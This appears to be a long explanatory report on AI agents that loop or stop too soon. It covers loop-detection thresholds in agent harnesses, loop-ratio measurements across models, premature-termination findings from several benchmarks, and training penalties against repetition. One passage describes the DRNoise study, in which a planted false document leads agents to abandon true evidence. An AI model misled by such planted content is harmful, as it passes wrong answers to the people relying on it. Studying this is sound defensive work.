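Rules for unchanged results depend on the outcome of the agent's actions, whatever those actions were. zeptoclaw's threshold is three unchanged screens in a row. Such a rule can catch an agent that clicks on different parts of a frozen page. But a clock or a rotating advertisement changes the screen's hash even if everything relevant stays the same, so the designer has to exclude such details from it.

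A plateau rule uses a measure of progress, such as the number of software tests that pass. If B(t) is the best score up to step t, the alarm goes off when

B(t) − B(t−k) < ε

where k is how many steps the agent has to improve and ε is the smallest improvement that matters. Suppose k is 4, ε is 1, and the number of passing tests after each step is 12, 15, 18, 18, 17, 18 and 18. At step 6, the best score is still three higher than it was at step 2. At step 7, it is no higher than at step 3, so the alarm goes off. This rule works however varied the agent's actions are, but an agent often has to read many files before it can repair anything. If k is shorter than that reading phase, the rule interrupts useful work.

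Some software instead uses a language model to judge progress. In KodeAgent, a model checks the conversation at regular intervals for loops or stalled plans. This method can detect an idea repeated in new words, but it adds model calls and can mistake a slow investigation for a stalled one.

### Choosing the threshold

A comment in code published by CleverThis explains the choice of threshold: a lower one would cause more false alarms, and a higher one would waste more time before the software detects a problem. Other projects use different thresholds. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection* describes an agent library's rule, which triggers on the third identical call. Calute, another agent library, has one threshold for a warning and a higher one for a critical alert.

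| Software | Identical calls | Repeated errors | Alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 4, with the same result | 3 from the same action | 6 cycles |
| Vstorm | 3 | – | 4 calls |
| Calute | Warning at 3, critical at 5 | – | Warning at 4, critical at 6 |
| CleverThis | 4 | 3 from the same tool, or 5 from any tools | – |
| zeptoclaw | 3 among the last 8 actions | – | – |

The exact threshold matters little for a loop that could run for thousands of steps. Raising it from three to six would have added about $10 to the accounting agent's costs. Even a threshold of 20 would have saved nearly all of the $50,000 if the agent's calls were identical. But if the agent tried a slightly different correction each time, it might never have reached even a threshold of three.

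Having two thresholds makes false alarms less disruptive. The software can first prompt the agent to reconsider without ending a useful run, then intervene more strongly if the repetition continues. Calute also limits each turn to 25 tool calls, even if neither of its repetition rules is triggered.

### A loop in different words

Suppose a coding agent wants to know why payments fail after 30 seconds. It searches the project for the setting that controls the delay, but the setting is on an outside server:

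| Step | Query | Files returned, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | payment timeout setting | client, retry, readme |
| 2 | timeout setting for payments | client, retry, readme |
| 3 | where is the payment timeout configured | retry, client, readme |
| 4 | configure payment time limit | client, retry, readme |
| 5 | payment request timeout value | client, readme, retry |

No query occurs twice, so a detector that requires identical calls never counts a repeat. OpenRouter's rule would reset the streak at every step. A rule that compares the exact text of the results would find only two identical results in a row, because the order changes at step 3.

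If the detector ignores the order of the files, all five results are the same, and a threshold of four triggers the alarm at step 4. But this version can also interrupt an agent that is reading through different parts of three long files. The detector could instead raise an alarm only if the passages returned are also the same.

Comparing the meaning of the queries would also catch this loop, but a similarity threshold loose enough to catch every rewording might block a useful search. "Payment timeout on the client" and "payment timeout on the server" are similar, but in this example the second could lead the agent to the answer.

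### A useful check that looks like a loop

The opposite mistake occurs when an agent has to wait. Suppose it starts a software build that takes ten minutes and checks it every two minutes:

| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Start the build | Accepted |
| 10:02 | Check the build | Running |
| 10:04 | Check the build | Running |
| 10:06 | Check the build | Running |
| 10:08 | Check the build | Running |
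| 10:10 | Check the build | Finished |

At 10:08 the agent has taken the same action and received the same output four times, which matches the first rule in OpenHands. If the harness ends the run then, the agent misses the result that arrives two minutes later.

Adding the elapsed time to each result would prevent this false alarm, because "running for 2 minutes" and "running for 4 minutes" are different texts. But it would also prevent a correct alarm if the build had frozen, because the elapsed time would keep changing. Reporting the number of completed parts is better, because that number stops changing if the build freezes.

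The designer could also give the agent a tool that waits until the build finishes before returning. One call would then replace five checks, and the model wouldn't have to read the conversation five times. The tool needs its own time limit, based on how long builds normally take. In this example, 30 minutes would allow for a slow build and still end the wait if the build froze.

### How much of a run consists of loops

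*TIDE* measures repetition after a run has ended, using the state of the environment instead of the agent's words. A cycle begins when the agent leaves a state and ends when it first returns to it. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of one step. Only an immediate repetition of a cycle counts as a loop. The measure is

loop ratio = actions in repeated cycles / all actions

Suppose an agent on a grid moves right, left, right, left and down. It then walks into a wall three times and moves right twice into new squares. The second right-and-left cycle counts as two repeated actions, and the second and third collisions count as two more. Four of the run's ten actions are repeats, so its loop ratio is 40%.

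The researchers tested 17 models in five environments. In BlocksWorld, the agent rearranges stacks of blocks, and in Frozen Lake it crosses a grid with holes in the ice. The others are Sudoku, a simulated household called AlfWorld and a simulated shop called WebShop. These are the loop ratios for eight of the models:

| Model | Frozen Lake | Sudoku | WebShop | BlocksWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
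| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.3% | 15.7% | 17.5% | 51.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0% | 22.5% | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 4.2% | 5.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Phi-4 | 24.3% | 21.0% | 2.6% | 12.3% | 0.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.4% | 1.0% | 35.7% | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.7% | 0.0% | 9.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

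The strongest models almost never looped in this sense. Larger models usually looped less than smaller ones from the same family. One exception was in Frozen Lake, where the larger Qwen3-Instruct model had a loop ratio of 37.7%, compared with 32.0% for the smaller one. Looping also depended on the environment. Phi-4-reasoning rarely looped in Frozen Lake, but more than a third of its actions in WebShop were part of loops.

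### Loops and improvement during a run

To compare loops with progress, *TIDE* measures how quickly an agent solves its tasks. If P_t is the share of tasks solved within t steps and T is the number of steps considered, the score is

(1/T) × Σ (P_t + P_{t+1})/2, for t from 0 to T − 1

Suppose T is 4, and an agent has solved 0%, 0%, 50%, 50% and 100% of its tasks after zero to four steps. Its score is (0 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75)/4 = 0.375. Another agent also solves everything but improves faster, reaching 50% after one step and 100% after two, so its score is 0.75.

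In Frozen Lake, all four models the researchers examined scored lower on tasks with higher loop ratios. Loops may not have caused all of the lower scores, because a difficult task can cause both loops and low scores, and an agent that fails has more steps left in which to repeat itself.

The researchers conclude that an agent needs a low loop ratio to improve well, but that a low ratio isn't enough. The results clearly support the second claim. Llama-3.1-8B had a loop ratio of only 5.4% in Frozen Lake but solved 12% of the tasks, and Phi-4 almost never looped in AlfWorld but failed three tasks out of four. The first claim is less certain, because the larger Qwen3-Instruct model had a loop ratio of 37.7% in Frozen Lake and still solved 61% of the tasks, slightly more than the smaller model, which looped less.

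The same experiments suggest that an agent's history can sometimes worsen its performance. Several models did better in Frozen Lake when they received only the task and the current observation. A harness could therefore try shortening the history when it detects a loop. But if the shortened history omits a failed action, the agent has no direct evidence that it already tried that action.

Computing the loop ratio also requires knowing the exact state of the environment. This is easy in Sudoku, where the state is the grid, but much harder for an agent that searches the web, because the useful state includes what the agent has learned. An agent that reads a second copy of an article has moved to a different page but may have learned nothing new.

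### Building in an end

No general test can decide whether any given program will halt, but a programmer can write a program that is guaranteed to halt. De Melo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that designers should build halting into an AI system instead of trying to prove afterwards that it halts.

A simple way to do this is to give the run a budget of B steps, where B is a whole number. The run is certain to end if three conditions hold:

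1. Every pass through any loop uses at least one step of the budget.
2. Nothing adds to the budget during the run, and the run stops when it reaches zero.
3. Every individual step finishes.

The loop can then make at most B passes. In the bisheng code, the programmer could count the rounds and have line 2 also require a count below 20. The program would also need a time limit for the model call on line 3, because a call that never returns prevents the counter from changing.

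Common setups can break these conditions. Albergotti's $5 credit would have limited the run if his account had not refilled it. A dollar budget doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop if some calls are free, because the agent can repeat those forever. A scheduler that restarts a stopped agent with a new budget creates an outer loop that needs its own limit. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks set default budgets, apply them along the whole feedback path and warn developers about paths that no budget covers.

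A limit reduces the damage but can leave the original problem unsolved. With a limit of $100, the accounting agent would have stopped after about 30 calls, but the corrupted record would still have been in the ledger. According to Churchill, the agent could also write directly to the company's billing databases, so 30 calls might have been enough to damage other records. He recommends that such an agent only propose corrections and hand the problem to a person when a tool fails in a way the agent can't resolve.

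## Agents that stop too soon

Any rule that ends useless investigations will also end some useful ones. A limit of 50 calls would have prevented almost all of the accounting agent's $50,000 bill, but it would also stop a repair that needed 51 calls before it was finished.

A decision about whether to end a run is wrong if it stops a run that would have succeeded or continues one that would not. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies agents' failures, calls it "premature termination" when an agent stops before it has met the task's requirements. Its term for the opposite error, "termination miss", covers only agents that keep acting after they have produced a final answer, not agents that keep searching and never answer.

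### Trading one error for the other

Suppose a harness ends a run after k steps in a row without progress. These six invented runs each have a limit of 40 steps:

| Run | Result without the rule | Longest stretch without progress before success | k = 3 | k = 8 | k = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Succeeds at step 6 | 2 steps | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| B | Succeeds at step 12 | 4 steps | Stopped | Succeeds | Succeeds |
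| C | Succeeds at step 20 | 7 steps | Stopped | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| D | Succeeds at step 31 | 12 steps | Stopped | Stopped | Succeeds |
| E | No progress after step 3 | – | 3 wasted steps | 8 wasted steps | 13 wasted steps |
| F | No progress after step 8 | – | 3 wasted steps | 8 wasted steps | 13 wasted steps |

Raising k from 3 to 8 keeps the rule from stopping runs B and C too soon, but adds ten wasted steps across runs E and F. Raising it to 13 does the same for run D and adds another ten wasted steps across E and F. Without the rule, E and F would waste 69 steps in total.

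The best threshold depends on how common each kind of run is. If one run in a hundred resembles D and fifty resemble E or F, raising k from 8 to 13 adds 250 wasted steps to save one run. The higher threshold is better only if one more success is worth more than 250 steps.

A threshold that works on one set of questions may also fail on the next. Luo chose the threshold for his trained detector so that at least 90% of its stop signals would be right on a set of practice questions. The detector gave only eleven stop signals on those questions, and on new questions only 62% of its signals were right. With a threshold strict enough to restore 90%, it would have caught only 0.6% of the points where stopping was safe. A stricter threshold reduces premature stops but misses more safe ones, so reducing both errors requires a better signal.

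### Agents that end their own runs

Agents also stop too soon when no outside rule forces them to. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max was assigned a whole research project. It stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds, when it had written a hypothesis and reported that it was ready for the next instruction. It ran no experiments and scored zero.

*LifeSearch* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro sometimes ask a follow-up question instead of doing the research. The test has no user to reply, so the question can end the run before the agent writes a report. Asking such a question would be sensible in a conversation.

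Premature stops accounted for most of the failures in *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on 51 tasks each. For every task, the agent received a published paper, its code and a bare cloud machine, and had to set up the software so that one of the paper's experiments would run. A hidden test then ran a short version of that experiment. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 51.0% of the tests and GPT-5.4-Mini passed 7.8%. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent had ended the run itself, often after checking something easier than the task required. For example, one hidden test briefly trained a language model and checked for a particular output file, so an installation that could only load the software library would fail.

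Some of these stops may have been reasonable, because the agents were told to run a simple test and couldn't see the real one. Agents in the same experiment also made the opposite error. Loop-like retries were more common in failed runs (56.9%) than in successful ones (41.0%).

### An outer loop that refuses the stop

A prompt can't correct an agent that has already ended its run. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) therefore wrapped the agent in a second program that can reopen the run. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, had to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. It started from a strong existing formula, the baseline.

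Even with a demanding prompt, the agent tended to settle on the first mechanism that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. When the researchers added a paragraph encouraging it to borrow mechanisms from other fields, it combined several mechanisms earlier but still stopped after one pass.

The outer program waits until an evaluation has finished, then sends a summary of the evidence to a separate judge, also running on GPT-5.5. Depending on the judge's decision, it does nothing, sends the agent a correction or reopens the run. In one run, it rejected a result that looked finished and made the agent try combinations it had skipped, though the run still ended with the baseline as its answer. In another run, the agent tried to stop at a candidate whose score was too close to the baseline for the difference to mean anything, and the program made it continue.

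The outer program also changed which candidate one run accepted. Two candidates had overall scores of 0.6774 and 0.6767, a difference within the noise. But the higher-scoring one reduced the model's accuracy in northern forests by 0.086, compared with 0.004 for the other. The judge accepted the lower-scoring candidate instead.

The extra search that ended with the baseline still made the baseline a better-supported answer. But the evidence comes from a few runs, too few to show how often the outer program improves a result, and one of the strongest candidates came from a run without that program.

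An outer program that refuses to let an agent stop can also create an investigation loop. The agent's permitted inputs left out lightning, wind and fires started by people, so there may be no formula that works well in every region. If there is none, a judge that insisted on one would never let the run end. Srinivasan and Paragiri's design allows a run to finish without a clear winner, with a record of what the agent tried and why it failed. The outer program would still need its own limit, as does any loop that restarts an agent.

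### Finding every item

Judging when to stop is especially hard when the task is to find every item in a set. An agent looking for one fact can check whether a candidate fits, but no item in a set is marked as the last, so the agent has to judge whether there are more it hasn't found.

Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, test this with 900 questions from 17 fields. One asks for every country with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. The results for four agents are below. The column for incomplete answers is calculated by subtraction, and some of those answers also contain wrong items:

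| Agent | Exactly right | Complete, with wrong items added | Incomplete | Nothing right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65% | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44% | 12% | 24% | 20% |
| o4 Mini Deep Research | 40% | 8% | 28% | 24% |

Gupta and colleagues describe premature stopping as a distinct failure, but they score only the final answers, so they don't measure what share of failures it causes. Counting incomplete answers wouldn't give that share, because an agent can also miss items by misreading a table, and an agent that stops early may get nothing right. On a question about airport punctuality, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly held all the data, reported that it couldn't open it and stopped. The Gemini agent met the same obstacle, kept searching and got part of the answer.

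Tests with different search limits give more direct evidence of how stopping early affects accuracy. OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* results from August 2026 include such tests of several newer models on these questions. With one search provider, Claude Opus 5 gave a complete and correct answer 34.8% of the time when limited to one search turn, 58.0% with a limit of five and 77.0% with a limit of 25. The average price per question rose from $0.12 to $0.74 and then $3.32. Each additional correct answer cost about $2.70 when the limit rose from one turn to five, and about $13.60 when it rose from five to 25. OpenRouter sells access to these models, and the models could read only excerpts of the search results, but the effect is large and appears with every search provider OpenRouter tested.

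More searching helped much less in Xie and colleagues' experiment on over-searching, where o4-mini did no better with a limit of nineteen searches than with a limit of three. Many of those questions needed only one or two facts or had no answer. The same limit can be too high for one kind of question and too low for another.

An agent can also stop before its list is complete, even though it is still unsure of its answer. In one of OpenRouter's examples, the task was to find the universities that appeared in three different rankings. The agent named Harvard and Yale with 55% confidence and missed Columbia, Princeton and Stanford. It had failed to make a separate query for one of the three rankings.

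A search agent could estimate how many items it has missed by using a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one search finds 20 items and a second, independent search finds 15, including 12 of the first 20. The second search therefore found 60% of the first search's items. If it also found 60% of the whole set, the set has 15/0.6 = 25 items. The two searches found 23 between them, so about two are still missing. However, searches by the same agent are rarely independent. If both tend to find well-known items, they overlap more than independent searches would, and the estimate is too low, which would encourage the agent to stop early.

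### Accepting a claim before checking it

An agent can also stop searching too soon when it finds a wrong answer that looks complete. *DRNoise* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks in which the agent must work out an answer from scattered records. In one, it must find the supplier that had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records lead to Brindle Components, but no single document gives that answer. In the misleading version, the researchers add one trade article that names Orison Fabrication instead, and they leave all the true records available.

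Four models solved 82–96% of the tasks without the false document and only 1–26% with it. On the tasks they had solved without it, their rate of switching to the false answer ranged from 72.6% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 98.1% (DeepSeek V4 Flash). A fifth model, Qwen3-32B, solved only 13% even without the false document.

The false document also cut GPT-5.4's average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5, and the number of runs that retrieved a complete chain of records fell from 45 to 16. In a baseline run, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on 68 tasks it had otherwise solved. It retrieved at least one true record in all 68 but a complete chain in only 10.

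*DRNoise* models research as a process that can stop before each new search. Suppose the agent needs to pass m stages to reach evidence that refutes the false claim. Before each search it stops with probability at most s, and each search it makes completes a stage with probability at least p. A search that completes nothing leaves the agent where it was, so what matters is whether it makes progress before it stops. With no limit on searches, its chance of reaching the refutation is therefore at least

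[(1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p)]^m

If s is 0.2, p is 0.5 and m is 3, an agent with no search limit gets through each stage with probability 2/3 and through all three with probability 30%. A limit of ten searches lowers the 30% only to 29%, so raising or removing a harness's limit does little for an agent that stops by itself. Halving the chance of stopping to 0.1 raises the 30% to 55%.

If an agent reaches the refutation with probability at least G, and then accepts the false claim with probability at most ε, its total chance of accepting the claim is at most 1 − (1 − ε)G. With ε at zero and G at 30%, the risk could be as high as 70%. This worst case assumes that the agent accepts the false claim every time it stops before reaching the refutation.

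The bound rests on strong assumptions. The limits s and p must hold at every point in the search, not just on average, and the records must be accurate. The chance of progress must also be above zero, but it can be zero even when the evidence is available, because an agent may never search for it. The researchers did not measure s, p or ε for any model.

They also did not measure how often agents accept the false claim before reaching the evidence against it. In one of the three runs they examined in detail, the agent stopped before it had that evidence. In the other two, the search results had already refuted the false answer. One of these agents had read that Rook Machining's shipment was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. It retrieved that record again two searches later and still named Rook Machining as the supplier that had delivered everything on time. It made nine searches, compared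 with five when it got the answer right without the false document, so more searching alone would not have helped.

A general instruction to verify the answer and keep searching raised GPT-5.4's score in the misleading version from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two narrower instructions, to be careful with summaries and rely on individual records, raised it to 67 and 64, but they made the task easier by describing the kind of document that contained the lie. When the researchers supplied all the records directly along with the false document, GPT-5.4 scored 91, so it could usually weigh the evidence when it didn't have to decide how much to collect.

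An agent that accepts a false claim but keeps working may still correct itself. *DeepRewind* (2026) tries to repair such mistakes by returning the agent to an earlier point in its research. It counts a commitment to a claim as premature only if later evidence in the same run contradicts the claim, so it can't detect cases where the agent accepted a false claim and stopped.

### Too little exploration in simple choices

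Language models also tend to explore too little in bandit tasks, as Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues reported in 2024. In these tasks, the player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards, as in best-arm identification, but tries to collect as much reward as possible along the way. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes the weakness as greedy behaviour, in which the model keeps choosing the option that has given the highest rewards so far. GPT-4 did better with some prompts, however.

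Suppose one button pays 60% of the time and another 40%. A greedy agent presses each once and then always presses the one with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, the better button fails on its only trial and the worse one pays. The better button's average then stays at zero while the other's stays above zero, so the agent never tries the better one again. Over the next 1,000 presses, it gets about 200 fewer payments than it would have from the better button.

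*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compared prompts that gave only a broad goal with prompts that told the model to explore. Models given only the goal often committed early to worse options. Telling them to explore helped, but GPT-4 still had difficulty when the gap between two options was 0.2, as in the example. These results are weak evidence about the frontier models of 2026.

In *When Greedy Wins*, whose subtitle refers to an "emergent exploitation bias", training on expert examples and training by trial and error both improved performance on bandit tasks. But a higher score doesn't prove that a model explores more, because in a short game it can score well by settling quickly on an option that is usually good. *DORA Explorer* (2026) uses a setting that favours exploration early in the game and exploitation later, without changing the model's training.

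An agent that takes hundreds of steps can still under-explore if most of them repeat what it has already tried.

### Training against repetition

Training can reduce repetition without rewarding an agent for novelty. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtract a small penalty from the reward whenever an observation exactly matches an earlier one in the same run. A new observation adds no reward, so the agent has to complete its task to get a positive reward.

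The penalty for each repeated observation is one-fortieth of the reward for success, so before any rescaling, twenty repeats cancel half of that reward. In AlfWorld, the simulated household, every impossible action produces the text "Nothing happens." The agent therefore gets no penalty for its first impossible action, but it gets one for each later impossible action, even a different one.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded in 94.0% of AlfWorld tasks, compared with 86.7% and 90.6% for two recent methods. In WebShop, the simulated shop, it succeeded in 78.3%, compared with 65.0% and 67.1%. Dupty and colleagues took the other methods' figures from earlier papers, so differences in set-up could explain part of the gains.

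A comparison with and without the penalty is better evidence that it works. After 100 steps of otherwise identical training, the agents had these results in AlfWorld rooms they had not seen before:

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Observations that repeated an earlier one | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Runs in which the agent found the object it needed | 64.8% | 85.9% |

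The researchers trained only one agent in each condition, so chance could account for some of the difference.

The penalty did not teach the agent when to give up. In failed runs, the fully trained agent had far fewer repeated observations than a competing agent (27% compared with 72%), but it kept exploring new states until it reached the 50-step limit.

The formula could also cause problems outside these environments. An agent watching a noisy television would avoid the penalty, although it would earn nothing. An agent waiting for a software build would receive a penalty each time it read "running". If an agent could end the run at any time, it could avoid further penalties by stopping early, so training against loops could encourage premature stops.

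### When patience is worth its cost

The harm a mistake could do is one reason for an agent to keep investigating. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of its answer, and another check would catch half of any errors. The check prevents a mistake in one run out of ten, so it is worthwhile if a mistake is worse than running ten checks. An agent therefore has more reason to keep checking when somebody will act on its answer without reading the sources, provided each check looks at different evidence, since rereading the same trade article would catch nothing.

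Agents should also be slower to give up when results come late, because a small chance of stopping at each step adds up over a long run. A no-progress rule makes stopping too soon more likely if it measures only the final result. Counting completed stages as progress would let the harness give a long task more time without doing the same for one that is making no progress.

Repeated failures by a source usually make the next attempt less likely to succeed, but not always. Zhang and colleagues' rule of stopping after five useless results did harm when the source recovered just after the fifth. Suppose half of all outages are permanent, and the rest are equally likely to end at any of the first six attempts. The first attempt then has a 1 in 12 chance of success. After five failures, the sixth has a 1 in 7 chance, the highest of any attempt, and after six failures the chance is zero. A limit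 of five would stop the agent just before the attempt most likely to succeed, while a limit of seven would allow one attempt that could not succeed.

A designer can let an agent stop sooner if the stop is easy to undo. A harness that saves the agent's notes and the state of its tools can resume the run when a user asks for more, a source recovers or a reviewer finds a gap. A premature stop then delays the investigation instead of ending it. Resuming the run won't undo the damage if the agent has already sent a wrong report or made a payment, so an agent that can take such actions needs the extra checks before it stops.
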